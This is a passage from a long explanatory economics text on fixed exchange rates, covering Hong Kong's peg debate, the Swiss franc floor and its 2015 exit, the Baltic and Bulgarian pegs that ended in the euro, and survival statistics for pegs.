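Keeping the peg meant five and a half years of falling prices for Hong Kong. Output shrank by about 6% in 1998, and unemployment rose from around 2% in 1997 to a peak above 8% in 2003. Singapore, which manages its currency against a basket, let it fall during the Asian crisis and had much milder deflation. Some of Hong Kong's losses came from a property market that had been greatly overpriced in 1997 and from the SARS epidemic in 2003. But a falling currency would still have spread the adjustment across wages, domestic prices and import prices, and eased the burden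 on debtors.

The Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero after the 2008 financial crisis, while China's boom helped Hong Kong recover quickly. Because of the peg, the HKMA could not raise rates to cool the housing market. It limited how much banks could lend on each home, and the government taxed property sales, but home prices nearly quadrupled between the end of 2008 and 2021. Starting in March 2022, the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points, as Hong Kong's economy was shrinking under pandemic restrictions. Home prices had fallen by more than a quarter by early 2025.

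Hong Kong interest rates do not match US rates exactly. In the summer of 2025 and for much of 2026, borrowers in Hong Kong paid less than US rates would suggest, because the carry trade had not closed the gap. Money flowing in to buy shares had lowered local rates, and the HKMA could not have chosen this or made it last.

### The case for changing it

In August 2026 the Hong Kong Securities and Futures Professionals Association asked the government to set up an expert committee on the currency, which would issue an interim report in 2027. As the mainland financial site 金融界 reported in *香港业界建议研究港元联汇改革* (2026), the association wants a wider trading band and a gradual move to a basket that includes the renminbi, the euro and gold. It thinks that Hong Kong has handed its monetary policy to the Federal Reserve and that the US dollar is in slow decline, with federal debt above $39 trillion and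 yearly interest above $1 trillion.

The rapid US rate rises that the association complains Hong Kong had to follow "in the past two years" came in 2022 and 2023. The Federal Reserve spent most of the past two years cutting rates or holding them. The association is right more broadly that Hong Kong's economy increasingly rises and falls with mainland China's, and that US interest rates suit it only by chance.

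Greenwood argued against most of the alternatives to the peg in an interview that The Standard (2026) published in April. He called a renminbi peg infeasible because people cannot freely convert the renminbi and the Chinese state controls its financial system. It would also expose Hong Kong even more to mainland slumps, such as the current one in property. A basket like Singapore's would be harder for the public to check, and a peg to both the US dollar and the renminbi would start arguments about the weights. He thinks a float would turn every political scare into a currency crisis, as in 1983. Greenwood designed the peg and sits on the committee that oversees it, so he is hardly neutral, but advocates of a renminbi link still have to explain how it could work while China restricts the movement of money.

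The HKMA could run a float far more competently in 2026 than Hong Kong could in 1983, when it had no inflation target, no real central bank and an approaching change of sovereignty. This weakens the objection to a float. But a float would give up the certainty that attracts business to Hong Kong, and the currency of a small financial centre can move a long way when foreign investors change their minds.

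A wider band is the most modest proposal. It would make the carry trade riskier, so Hong Kong's interest rates could differ more from US rates. *HK's yuan push would not undermine local dollar, peg, Greenwood says* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Greenwood has suggested the opposite, a band of only 7.79 to 7.81, though he stressed that this was for academic discussion. A carry trader in that band could never lose more than 0.26% on the exchange rate, so traders would close any large gap between interest rates within weeks. A swing like that of 2025 would have much less room to build up, but Hong Kong would have even less control over its own interest rates.

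Any change would also lead people to ask what might change next, as Cavallo's plan for a currency basket did in Argentina in 2001. Hong Kong could make such a change more safely in a calm year, with the currency in the middle of its band, but its government would then have little reason to take the risk.

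## The Swiss franc floor, 2011–2015

When the HKMA sells Hong Kong dollars at 7.75, it stops its currency from rising. That ought to be easier than stopping a fall, because it can create as many Hong Kong dollars as people want to buy. The Swiss National Bank (SNB), Switzerland's central bank, promised only to limit its currency's rise. In September 2011 it said it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 Swiss francs. It kept the promise for more than three years, then dropped it without warning on 15 January 2015, although it could still have created every franc it needed.

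Investors worried about the euro-area debt crisis had been buying francs for safety. By the summer of 2011 the franc was so expensive that the Swiss National Bank (SNB) feared falling prices, and it had already cut its interest rate to zero. On 6 September the SNB announced that it would enforce the minimum rate "with the utmost determination" and buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities". The franc lost about 8% at once, according to Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011). The European Central Bank offered no help, and its statement (ECB, 2011) took note of a decision that the SNB had made "under its responsibility".

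### Holding a currency down

Suppose a fund offers the SNB €1 billion at the floor. The SNB credits the fund's bank with 1.2 billion newly created francs and adds the euros to its reserves, so both sides of its balance sheet grow by CHF 1.2 billion. The SNB cannot run out of francs, whereas a central bank that sells reserves to stop its currency from falling can run out of reserves. Martin (2016), in *Comments on "Reverse Speculative Attacks"*, summarises the conventional wisdom that a central bank resisting a rise in its currency only has to supply as much of it as people want.

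The interest-rate defence, however, is much weaker against a rise. To discourage people from buying francs, the SNB has to charge them for holding francs. Suppose traders expect the euro to drop to 1.00 franc if the floor is abandoned, so that anyone who bought francs at 1.20 would gain 20%. At an interest rate of minus 0.75% a year, holding francs for a month costs about 0.06%, so the bet is worth making if there is one chance in 300 that the floor will be abandoned that month. To deter people who see one chance in twenty, the SNB would have to charge 1% a month. Sweden could charge 500% a year for borrowed kronor, but the SNB could not charge that much on deposits, because people would withdraw banknotes, which cost almost nothing to hold. In *After the minimum exchange rate*, SNB board member Fritz Zurbrügg (2015) was already urging people not to avoid the charge by shifting to cash, even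 though the rate was only minus 0.75%.

The SNB therefore had to rely on buying foreign currency and on traders believing it would continue. It bought CHF 188 billion in 2012, when the debt crisis was at its worst. It bought nothing in 2013, after the ECB promised to support its members' government bonds and investors calmed down. Its foreign currency holdings grew from about CHF 220 billion in August 2011 to CHF 490 billion at the end of 2014, about 75% of Switzerland's yearly output, according to the SNB's vice chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine (2015), in *Swiss monetary policy facts... and fiction*.

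### Why the expected cost rose

In the second half of 2014 traders came to expect that the ECB would create euros to buy government bonds, a policy called quantitative easing. This lowers euro interest rates and usually weakens the euro, and anyone who sold euros for francs at the floor was in effect selling them to the SNB. Danthine described a second effect, on Swiss savers. Switzerland earns more abroad than it spends there, and its savers normally invest the difference in other countries because interest rates are higher. By late 2014 the gap in interest rates had almost vanished, so they had less reason to send their money out of the country.

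On 18 December the SNB announced a negative interest rate on banks' deposits and said it had resumed buying foreign currency. Thomas Jordan, its chairman, called the defence of 1.20 "absolutely necessary" that month, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Niepelt's *1.20 No Longer*. In January he told Swiss television that negative rates did not hinder the SNB's ability to intervene without limit. Danthine then told another Swiss broadcaster that the cap on the franc must remain the pillar of monetary policy, according to ForexLive's *CHF cap at 1.2000 vs EUR must remain pillar of monetary policy* (2015). When asked whether ECB bond purchases could make the cap harder to defend, he said this was "very possible".

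About 60 hours after that interview, at 10:30 on Thursday 15 January, the SNB ended the floor and cut its deposit rate to minus 0.75%. The euro dropped from 1.20 francs to as little as 0.8517, according to Daily FT's *Switzerland ends euro minimum exchange rate, cuts interest rate* (2015). That is a 29% fall in the euro, or a 41% rise in the franc. The euro soon recovered to about one franc. Shares in Switzerland's largest companies lost about $100 billion in value that day, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling*.

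### The SNB's reasons

Jordan first argued that the economy needed the floor less than before. In *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* (2015), he said the floor was "no longer justified" because the franc had fallen against the dollar along with the euro. By April, in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* (2015), he put more weight on the cost of keeping the floor, which would have taken permanent purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude".

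The first explanation is weak. Before the exit, the SNB forecast that prices would fall slightly in 2015. Afterwards, Zurbrügg expected them to fall much further and the economy to slow, and Jordan called the franc significantly overvalued. Britain's peg in 1992 had kept interest rates too high for an economy in recession, but the Swiss floor was still pushing prices and output in the direction the SNB wanted. The cost of the purchases must therefore explain the decision.

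Jordan put that cost at CHF 100 billion a month, as Swissinfo reported in *National Bank head defends currency move*. In six months the purchases would have come to CHF 600 billion, about as much as Switzerland produces in a year. If the SNB had then abandoned the floor and the euro had dropped to 1.00 franc, the bank would have lost CHF 100 billion on those purchases alone, and the people who had sold it the euros would have gained the same amount.

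Danthine gave two reasons for fearing a balance sheet of that size. One was that the SNB would eventually have to take the extra francs out of circulation to prevent inflation, and no central bank had ever done this with a balance sheet several times larger than its country's output. The other was that a bad year could already cost the SNB more than its entire capital. Danthine acknowledged that a central bank can keep operating with debts larger than its assets, but he thought prolonged losses could raise doubts about its ability to control inflation. Such losses would also end its payments to the federal government and the cantons, some of which relied on the money to balance their budgets. The SNB reported a record loss of CHF 23.3 billion for 2015, mostly on foreign currency, though it could still pay a dividend from earlier years' profits.

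*Reverse Speculative Attacks* (Amador, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. When demand for its currency rises, the central bank has to expand its balance sheet to keep the peg, which exposes it to a larger loss if the peg ends. If it cannot tolerate losses beyond some level, it will abandon the peg early and take a smaller loss to avoid exceeding that level. This reverses the attack in Krugman's 1979 model, because people force the bank to give up the peg by selling it reserves instead of buying them.

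The SNB's estimate of CHF 100 billion a month also depended on what traders believed. A week after the exit, the ECB announced bond purchases of €60 billion a month, worth CHF 72 billion at the old floor. Most people who sold bonds to the ECB would not have put the money into francs, so the SNB would have had to buy as much as Jordan feared only if many traders were betting that the floor would soon end. As in Obstfeld's models, their doubts would have made the floor harder to keep. Danthine thought the pressure would have lasted anyway, unlike in 2012, because it came from ECB policy and the disappearance of the interest rate gap.

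Two days after the exit, Jordan told newspapers that the SNB had long discussed the conditions for abandoning the floor. One, according to Swissinfo's *SNB president defends shock move*, was that diverging monetary policies would force it to buy more and more foreign currency, which had happened in the previous two weeks. So the promise had conditions that the public did not know about. Britain and Sweden could probably have borrowed more foreign currency in 1992, but nobody can say how much more, so one can argue that they were close to running out. The SNB could create francs without limit, so its exit shows that a central bank can break a monetary promise it still has the means to keep.

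### What option prices implied

A put option on the euro gives its owner the right to sell euros at a set price. While the floor was in force, options to sell in three months' time at about 1.164 francs, which was below the floor, cost 0.21 centimes (hundredths of a franc) per euro on average, so buyers thought the floor might be abandoned. As with Hong Kong, to work out how likely they thought this was, we need an estimate of what the exchange rate would have been without the floor.

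For each of 848 trading days, Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, estimated the chance that the floor would end and the euro's value without it. He used an early version of the model that he and colleagues later applied to Hong Kong. In this model, the currency floats once the peg breaks.

Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, assumed that traders expected the SNB to replace the floor with a lower one that was sure to hold. They used put prices to estimate where that lower floor would be, and then how likely the euro was to be below 1.20 francs in three months.

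| Period | Chance that the floor ends within three months (Jermann) | Chance that the euro is below 1.20 in three months (Hertrich and Zimmermann) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | Usually above 25% | 50%, falling below 40% |
| Spring and summer 2012 | About 10% by mid-year | Up to 50% |
| Late 2012 | About 25% | About 35% |
| Summer 2014, before late August | About 5% | Between 0% and 30% |
| Last months of the floor | About 20% | About 50% |

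Much of the difference in the last row comes from Hertrich and Zimmermann's method, so their figure there is weak evidence that traders saw the exit coming. In the last months their model put the expected lower floor at about 1.15 francs. A euro that starts at 1.20 and can fall only to 1.15 is about as likely to end up below 1.20 as above it, whatever traders think of the SNB. Their model therefore gives a figure near 50% whenever the euro is close to 1.20 and the assumed lower floor is a few centimes below that, as in the spring of 2012 and at the end of 2014. Jermann's estimates are a better guide to the chance of an exit, although they may exaggerate it, as the Hong Kong estimates probably do.

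Jermann's estimate of a 20% chance of exit within three months implies about 7% for any one month. On these estimates, an exit in January was unlikely but plausible. Traders seem to have misjudged the size of the currency move more than the likelihood of an exit. From late 2012, Jermann usually estimated that the euro would have been worth close to 1.20 francs without the floor, though the estimates moved further from 1.20 in the last two months. Hertrich and Zimmermann's estimate of 1.15 was also far above where the euro settled.

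Jermann's estimates also moved with the campaign for the Swiss Gold Initiative, a proposal to make the SNB hold a fifth of its assets in gold and never sell any. The proposal would have made further large purchases of euros very expensive. The estimated chance that the floor would survive three months fell from over 95% in early August 2014 to about 75% in mid-October. It recovered to about 90% in late November as polls turned against the proposal, which voters rejected on 30 November. Some commentators suggested that the campaign had influenced the decision to end the floor, but Jordan denied it.

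Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2015), in *Did Markets Anticipate the Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap?*, looked for signs in the days and hours before the exit that traders expected it. Mirkov worked at the SNB. The paper used option prices to estimate the range that had an 80% chance of containing the exchange rate in three months, and found it broadly stable until the announcement. Currency dealers also had not widened the gap between their buying and selling prices for the franc against other currencies, as they do when they expect trouble.

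The three economists also studied 14 speeches in which Jordan or his predecessor, Philipp Hildebrand, repeated the phrase "utmost determination". The 80% range was about half a centime narrower on the days of those speeches, after allowing for other influences. Traders took the SNB's assurances seriously, and some presumably bought less protection as a result.

### Why the SNB gave no warning

Critics accused the SNB of misleading the public, and Danthine's interview was the most awkward example. Jordan replied that in such cases the bank cannot change its message until it announces the decision. If it had announced on a Monday that the floor would end on Friday, everyone with euros could have sold them to the SNB at 1.20 and bought them back at about 1.00 at the weekend. Traders who expected such an announcement would have sold even earlier, for the same reason they attack early in Krugman's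 1979 model. In a 2018 interview reported in Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided 'enormous' speculative attack, says SNB's Jordan*, he said that a signal would have caused an explosion of the SNB's balance sheet without any benefit.

The argument is sound, but it implies that a central bank's denials are least informative when people most need to know whether a floor will hold. A bank that plans to drop its floor on Thursday has to say on Monday that the floor will stay, just as a bank that means to keep it would. Jordan maintained that the SNB had protected its credibility by acting promptly, and would have damaged it by defending a floor it no longer thought sustainable. That may be true of its credibility on price stability, but people have little reason to believe its next promise of unlimited purchases.

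The Czech National Bank showed that a central bank can give some warning before it ends a floor. From November 2013 it kept the koruna from strengthening past 27 to the euro, and it promised to keep this floor until at least a stated date, which it postponed several times. It ended the floor on 6 April 2017, soon after the last of those dates. *A look back at the discontinued exchange rate commitment* (Filáček and Král, 2017) reports that the bank's foreign currency purchases grew as the exit neared and came to €75 billion by March. In the last quarter alone, its reserves rose from 47% to 70% of GDP, according to Business Recorder (2017).

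An increase of the same proportion in Switzerland would have been about CHF 150 billion, half of what Jordan expected to spend in three months. The Czech experience supports his claim that a warning invites heavy buying. It also supports his critics, because the exit was mild. The koruna rose 1.64%, compared with 12.3% for the franc over a comparable period, according to Record Financial Group's *CZK and CHF* (2017). Many investors had already bought their koruna and needed buyers for them. Miroslav Singer, a former governor of the Czech bank, had said in 2015 that nobody would want the bank to surprise the market as the Swiss did. Jordan called the comparison unfair because the franc is a safe haven and the euro was falling when the SNB left.

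The SNB kept buying foreign currency after the exit. It bought CHF 86.1 billion in 2015, most of it in January, but no longer promised to hold any particular exchange rate.

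## Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Bulgaria: pegs that ended in the euro

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Bulgaria announced the end of their pegs months ahead, whereas the Swiss National Bank had to end its exchange-rate floor without warning. Nobody could profit from knowing the date, because each country replaced its currency with the euro at the rate it had already been defending. Before adopting the euro, Latvia held its peg through a 25% fall in output, a deeper slump than the one that ended Argentina's peg.

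### What each law required

Estonia left the rouble in June 1992 and issued the kroon at eight to the German mark. By law its central bank, Eesti Pank, could issue more kroons only as its gold and foreign reserves grew, and it could not devalue. This currency board was meant to restore trust in a financial system that inflation and a banking crisis had seriously damaged, according to Eesti Pank's *Annual Report 1993. Estonian Monetary Policy in 1993*. It also suited a new central bank because a currency board needs no sophisticated monetary operations, as a Deutsche Bundesbank speech later observed.

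Lithuania followed in April 1994 with a currency board that fixed the litas at four to the dollar. The prime minister and the IMF wanted the board, while the central bank, the commercial banks and some industrialists opposed it. Under the Law on the Credibility of the Litas, gold and foreign reserves had to cover all notes and coin, the balances banks held at the central bank, and any securities the central bank issued. The Bank of Lithuania (2017) describes this on its museum's website as the end of its autonomous monetary policy. An escape clause in the law let the central bank, in coordination with the government, change the rate in extraordinary circumstances if keeping it would damage the economy.

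Lithuania later changed its anchor without a crisis. In 1999 it planned to peg the litas to a basket of dollars and euros (Bank of Lithuania 2019). In 2001 parliament instead amended the law to allow a switch to the euro at the market rate without extraordinary circumstances. On 2 February 2002 the litas moved from 4 per dollar to 3.4528 per euro, which left its value that day unchanged. Cavallo had announced a similar switch in Argentina ten months earlier, but his government was already struggling to borrow, while Lithuania was moving towards a currency it hoped to adopt.

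Bulgaria adopted a currency board after a banking collapse. About a third of its banks had closed, and in February 1997 alone prices more than tripled. From July 1997 the central bank law set the exchange rate at 1,000 leva to the mark and required reserves to cover all the central bank's monetary liabilities. The law banned the central bank from lending to the government. It could lend to commercial banks only in an emergency that threatened the whole system, and only out of reserves beyond those needed for full cover.

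Latvia had no currency board law. Its central bank pegged the lat to a basket of currencies and, from 2005, to the euro at about 0.70 lats per euro. It also chose to keep its interest rate close to the ECB's, an arrangement that Blanchard, Griffiths and Gruss (2013) call a "quasi currency board" in *Boom, Bust, Recovery*.

### Latvia loses its foreign lenders

Latvia's output grew by almost 90% between early 2000 and the end of 2007. Swedish and other Nordic banks supplied much of the money for this growth by lending to their Latvian subsidiaries. The debts of banks in Latvia to banks abroad rose from 6% of output to almost 54%, and the price of a flat in Riga quadrupled in three years. Inflation reached 10% in 2007 while mortgages in euros cost less than 6%, so real interest rates were negative. By then more than 85% of loans were in foreign currency, nearly all of them in euros. The current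 account deficit peaked at 25% of output.

The boom was already fading when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Parex, Latvia's largest domestically owned bank, relied heavily on foreign depositors and had no parent company to rescue it. Between June and December it lost a third of its deposits. The state nationalised it and then limited withdrawals. As people changed lats into foreign currency, the Bank of Latvia sold €1.15 billion, a quarter of its reserves, in three months.

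A strict currency board could not have helped the Latvian bank Parex. The government avoided this limit by placing deposits and Treasury bills with Parex, which used the bills to borrow from the central bank. Blanchard and colleagues think output would probably have fallen much further if the authorities had followed a strict board's rules.

The Swedish and Danish central banks lent Latvia foreign currency until a larger rescue was ready. According to *How Great Is Latvia's Success Story*, the IMF, the European Commission and several governments then agreed to lend €7.5 billion in instalments, on condition that Latvia cut its deficit and carried out reforms. The €7.5 billion was about a third of Latvia's annual output. The Nordic banks covered their subsidiaries' losses and promised to keep funding them.

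### The argument over devaluing

Many economists advised Latvia to devalue because they expected an internal devaluation to be slow and difficult. The government and the central bank refused because they feared inflation, bankruptcies among people with euro loans, and losing their chance to adopt the euro. The European Union, the ECB and the Nordic authorities supported them, partly because they worried that a crisis in Latvia would spread. The IMF was more sceptical but accepted the decision.

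Devaluing the lat would have put borrowers in real danger, but an internal devaluation does too. Suppose a household earns 700 lats a month and owes €500 a month on its mortgage, which is about 351 lats, or half its income. If the lat loses 20% of its value, the payment rises to 439 lats, or 63% of income. If the peg holds and the household's pay falls by 20% instead, the payment stays at 351 lats but still takes 63% of income. Blanchard and colleagues estimated that a 20% devaluation of either kind would cost households 5% of GDP and firms almost 9%. An internal devaluation spreads the loss over a longer time.

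Euro loans made leaving the peg more damaging, but they also made the peg easier to hold. In June 2009, amid rumours that Latvia would devalue, the three-month interest rate in lats reached 21%. Rates on euro loans rose much less, so defending the peg spared most borrowers, unlike in Britain in 1992.

The budget cuts hurt more people. The Latvian government that had agreed to the rescue fell in February 2009. In June its successor, under Valdis Dombrovskis, cut the public wage bill by another 20% and also cut pensions and tax allowances. The constitutional court later struck down the pension cuts. Tax rises and spending cuts came to about 8% of GDP in 2009 and another 5.4% in 2010. By July 2009 the European Union and the IMF had agreed to pay out more of the loan. The three-month interest rate fell to 11% by September and 3% by February 2010.

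| | End of 2007 | Worst point | Mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (end of 2007 = 100) | 100 | 75, in the third quarter of 2009 | 89 |
| Unemployment | 6% | Over 21%, in early 2010 | 11.4% |

Most of the fall in Latvia's output came before the budget cuts took effect. Blanchard and colleagues attribute it mainly to the loss of credit and to people putting off spending until they knew what would happen. By January 2010, new car registrations had dropped to a tenth of their 2007 level.

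### Wages, productivity and emigration

A country can become more competitive without cutting wages. If a factory pays ten people 700 lats a month each to make 1,000 shirts, each shirt costs 7 lats in wages. If it dismisses two of them and the other eight still make 1,000 shirts, the wage cost per shirt falls by 20%, to 5.60 lats.

During Latvia's internal devaluation, labour costs per unit of output fell by almost 25% between the third quarter of 2008 and the end of 2009, then stayed roughly level. Pay cuts contributed at first, above all in the public sector, where wages fell by more than 20%. In manufacturing, which competes with foreign firms, wages barely fell before they started rising again, and most of the fall in unit labour costs came from higher output per worker. Blanchard and colleagues checked whether dismissals of the least productive staff had distorted the figures. Shifts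 in employment between industries changed the wage figures by less than 2%, and shifts between skill levels by about 3%.

Exporters kept most of the savings. Their prices fell only as much as their foreign competitors' prices did, and wages fell from a peak of 58% of Latvia's output to 46%. Exports still grew by more than 40% from their low point, while the economies of Latvia's trading partners grew by 11%. Blanchard and colleagues think higher profits encouraged firms to produce more for export. The economist David Romer, discussing their paper, saw no internal devaluation in the usual sense, because Latvian prices had not fallen relative to foreign ones. He suggested that exporters might simply have been lucky.

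Latvia's net emigration from the start of 2008 came to 5.7% of the population, and the leavers were slightly younger and better educated than those who stayed. Without the extra departures that the crisis caused, the unemployment rate would have been three to six percentage points higher. Only 20% of those who left during the crisis planned to return within five years, according to a survey of their relatives, and Latvia has to fund its own pensions and defence from a smaller workforce. Economists usually approve when unemployed Americans move to another state for work, but the federal government pays much of what a shrinking US state needs.

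### The dispute over Latvia's success

In March 2013 Dombrovskis said that two years of rapid growth showed the strategy was probably right. *Latvia's Economic Potential* (Moore, 2013) reported that Latvia had also repaid the IMF in full, several years early. Krugman, who by Dombrovskis's account had called Latvia "the new Argentina" in 2008, was unimpressed. Latvia's figures from 2007 to 2013 reminded him of US figures from 1929 to 1935, when the Great Depression was far from over.

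The disagreement is about how overheated Latvia was in 2007. At the time, the European Commission thought output was 3% above what the economy could sustain, but by 2013 it had raised that estimate to 12%. If the later figure is right, sustainable output in 2007 was about 89 on the table's scale. Latvia's output was at that level in mid-2013, so Blanchard and colleagues could call the recovery largely complete. But that assumes Latvia's sustainable output did not grow for more than five years, which is hard to believe of a poor country catching up with its neighbours, even one that lost almost 8% of its population.

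Krugman doubted that any economy could run 12% above its capacity. IMF data for advanced countries since 1980 showed only four gaps above 10%, and he thought at least the Greek one came from a faulty method. He allowed that Blanchard and his colleagues had used a more careful method, but argued that if they were right, Latvia held no lessons for anyone else, because hardly any other country would have so much excess to shed or such fast productivity growth. Blanchard and his colleagues also warned against applying the lesson to southern Europe, where similar cuts had accompanied shrinking economies. All three worked at the IMF, two of them on the Latvian programme, so they were partly judging their own work.

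Kristin Forbes, who also commented on the paper, presented evidence from 85 countries between 2007 and 2011. Countries that let their currencies fall sharply grew more slowly at first, but after six quarters they were growing faster than they otherwise would have. Probably few of them owed as much in foreign currency as Latvia, so devaluation might have helped Latvia less. Latvia's experience shows that a peg can survive a slump on the scale of the 1930s, but nobody can tell whether devaluing would have made the slump shallower.

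### Why these governments held on

Estonia and Lithuania also kept their pegs in 2009, although each country's output fell by about 15%. Like Latvia, they wanted to adopt the euro. A candidate has to keep its exchange rate stable for at least two years in ERM II, the successor to the ERM, and meet limits on inflation, deficits and debt. A devaluation would have delayed adoption by years. Adoption would end attacks on their currencies and let their banks borrow from the ECB.

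In Obstfeld's escape-clause models, an end date can lead a government to keep a peg it would otherwise break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 3 a year by holding a peg in a slump and 8 once by breaking it. If it expects three more bad years, it will break the peg, since 9 is more than 8. If it can adopt the euro in two years, it will lose only 6 by holding the peg and will keep it, even without counting the value of entry.

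Sweden and Italy hoped for a similar reward in 1992, but the Danish and French referendums made it doubtful, and neither country had a rescue comparable to Latvia's. The Latvian government was also a safer borrower than Argentina's, because its net debt was below 15% of output at the end of 2008.

Dombrovskis stayed in office until December 2013, an unusually long time for a European leader in those years. He could blame earlier governments for the slump, and Blanchard and colleagues think voters gave him credit for growth even while unemployment was high. They also mention influences that nobody can measure, such as memories of the harsh 1990s and a sense of unity in the face of Russia.

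### Ending a peg by keeping it

| Country | Peg | Euro adoption | Units of old currency per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 8 kroons per mark from 1992 | 1 January 2011 | 15.6466 |
| Latvia | About 0.70 lats per euro from 2005 | 1 January 2014 | 0.702804 |
| Lithuania | 3.4528 litas per euro from 2002 | 1 January 2015 | 3.4528 |
| Bulgaria | 1,000 old leva per mark from 1997 | 1 January 2026 | 1.95583 |

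Germany converted its marks at 1.95583 to the euro. Estonia had pegged the kroon at eight to the mark in 1992, and it adopted the euro at the equivalent rate of 15.6466 kroons. Bulgaria's rate is also 1.95583, because the lev had been worth one mark since the country removed three zeros from its currency in 1999.

A planned move to the euro gives traders no reason to rush to sell early, as they do in Krugman's 1979 model. When a country is certain to adopt the euro at the existing rate, a trader who sells litas a day, a week or a month beforehand gets the same number of euros as one who waits. Governments could therefore publish the date and prepare openly. Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas, provided that the central bank's power to issue litas would lapse once the Council of the European Union admitted the country to the euro. A separate law told the central bank to exchange litas for euros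 free of charge, with no limit on time or amount. Estonia regulated the swap in its own *Act on Introduction of Euro*. A Lithuanian who had saved 3,452.80 litas got €1,000, whereas Argentina's government had converted dollar deposits into pesos that soon lost more than half their value.

A country that plans to end its peg by adopting the euro needs the consent of other governments. In 2006 the European Commission turned Lithuania down because its inflation was 0.1 percentage points above the limit, and the country had to hold its peg for more than another eight years, through the slump of 2009. Until the decision is final, traders can still bet that a candidate will fail.

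A country that adopts the euro also no longer has its own currency to devalue. Blanchard and colleagues supported Latvia's entry because a country that intends to peg is better off with a central bank that can lend to its banks. They warned that Latvia might later have the same trouble adjusting as southern Europe. Krugman was puzzled by their optimism because he saw no reason to think Latvia could adjust so quickly again.

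### Bulgaria's entry in 2026

Bulgaria kept its currency board for more than 28 years, the longest of the four. The board held even in 2014, when a run closed one of the largest banks and the authorities froze deposits for months. In July 2025 the European Parliament backed Bulgaria's entry by 531 votes to 69 (BGNES, *Bulgaria is now in the euro area*), and on 8 July the Council gave its final approval (Falagiarda, Gartner and Osterloh, 2025, *Bulgaria adopts the euro*). Finance ministers fixed the conversion at the lev's existing central rate (BTA, *Bulgaria Clears Last Hurdle to Eurozone Entry on January 1, 2026*). Bulgaria became the 21st member of the euro area on 1 January 2026 (ECB, 2026, *Bulgaria introduces the euro*).

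Many Bulgarians had feared that shops would use the change to raise prices. Inflation has been high since then, reaching 6.3% in May 2026 by the EU's harmonised measure, the highest in the euro area, according to Europe Sun's *Confirmed* (2026). The national measure was 6.0% in October, according to the Romanian outlet Gândul's *Vecinii de la sud de Dunăre dau România drept exemplu negativ* (2026). The head of Bulgaria's statistics office attributed at most 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of this to the euro and mainly blamed fuel. The ECB and the Bulgarian central bank also put the euro's effect at 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the European Commission put it at about 0.2, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wysokie ceny żywności przytłaczają Bułgarów. Jest drożej niż Polsce*. Prices rose by 5.4% in the first ten months of the year, so the 0.3% that BNT's *After Euro Adoption in Bulgaria* (2026) gives as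 total inflation since the changeover can only be the euro's own contribution.

Average pay in Bulgaria was 10.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. In August 2026 the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Miało być drożej, a nie jest*) found no clear boost to investment or exports from the euro, but growing public support for it. Inflation now makes borrowing cheaper in real terms in Bulgaria than elsewhere in the euro area. Inflation also lowered real borrowing costs in Latvia before 2008. The Bulgarian government can restrain a boom with its budget and limits on bank lending, but it can no longer devalue afterwards.

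## How long pegs last and what it costs leaders to break them

Historians mostly write about pegs that broke in a crisis or narrowly survived one, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how long an ordinary peg lasts. Obstfeld and Rogoff concluded in 1995 that "literally only a handful" of countries had kept a tightly fixed exchange rate for five years or more. They set aside small tourist economies, oil states and tiny dependent territories, many of which had done better.

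Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, checked the claim against 125 countries from 1973 to 2004, leaving out those with fewer than 400,000 people. They counted a currency as pegged in a calendar year if its month-end exchange rate against a larger country's currency stayed within the same ±2% band all year. Under this definition, a devaluation ends a peg, and a new one begins if the country holds the new rate for a full year.

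One study found 398 pegs, about three per country. Some 44% lasted a single year and only 30% reached five years, so Obstfeld and Rogoff were right that most pegs are short. But a fair number last, and on average 32 countries at any time had held a peg for at least five years. That average fell to 17 between 1994 and 1998, but the number was back at 36 by 2000. Obstfeld and Rogoff made their count just after the European crises, Mexico's collapse and a devaluation by the African countries that use the CFA franc, when long pegs were unusually rare.

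The definition misses some of the quickest failures. Sweden's ECU peg, which lasted from May 1991 to November 1992, is left out because it never covered a full calendar year. Klein and Shambaugh acknowledged that they could not identify governments that tried to peg and failed within the year. The data also understate the length of pegs still running in 2004, because they count only the time up to then.

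### Old pegs seldom break

A peg's chance of lasting another year rises steeply with its age.

| Year of the peg or float | Pegs that survive this year, among those that survived the year before | Floats that do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 56% | 66% |
| Third | 71% | 75% |
| Fourth | 86% | 80% |
| Fifth | 88% | 89% |
| Sixth | 92% | 90% |

An importer who signs a contract in a pegged currency therefore has better odds of the peg holding than the short life of the typical peg suggests. Of the countries with a peg in any given year, 82% still had one a year later, and 55% stayed pegged without a break for five years. These rates are high even though many pegs fail early, because long-lasting pegs account for a large share of the years that countries spend pegged. If nine countries peg their currencies for one year each and a tenth does so for 21 years, the tenth accounts for 21 of the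 30 pegged years.

Klein and Shambaugh also fitted a formula in which the risk that a peg breaks at age t is proportional to t^(λ−1), so the risk falls with age if λ is below 1. They estimated λ at 0.84. In the same formula, pegs to the dollar were almost twice as likely to break in any year as pegs of the same age to other currencies.

The falling risk could mean that a peg grows stronger as people come to trust it and sign contracts that depend on it, as Argentines did. Or weak pegs may simply fail early, so that the ones remaining are strong. The survival figures look the same either way, and the equation accounts for only a few differences between countries, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

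A table published with the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025) classifies exchange rates by how they behaved up to April 2025, regardless of what governments say about them. Of the 36 countries that had long pegs in 2000, a comparison with this table shows that 28 still had an ordinary peg or a currency board, or had adopted the dollar. Four more, including Austria and the Netherlands, were in the euro. The other four, Argentina, China, Lebanon and Syria, had moved to something looser.

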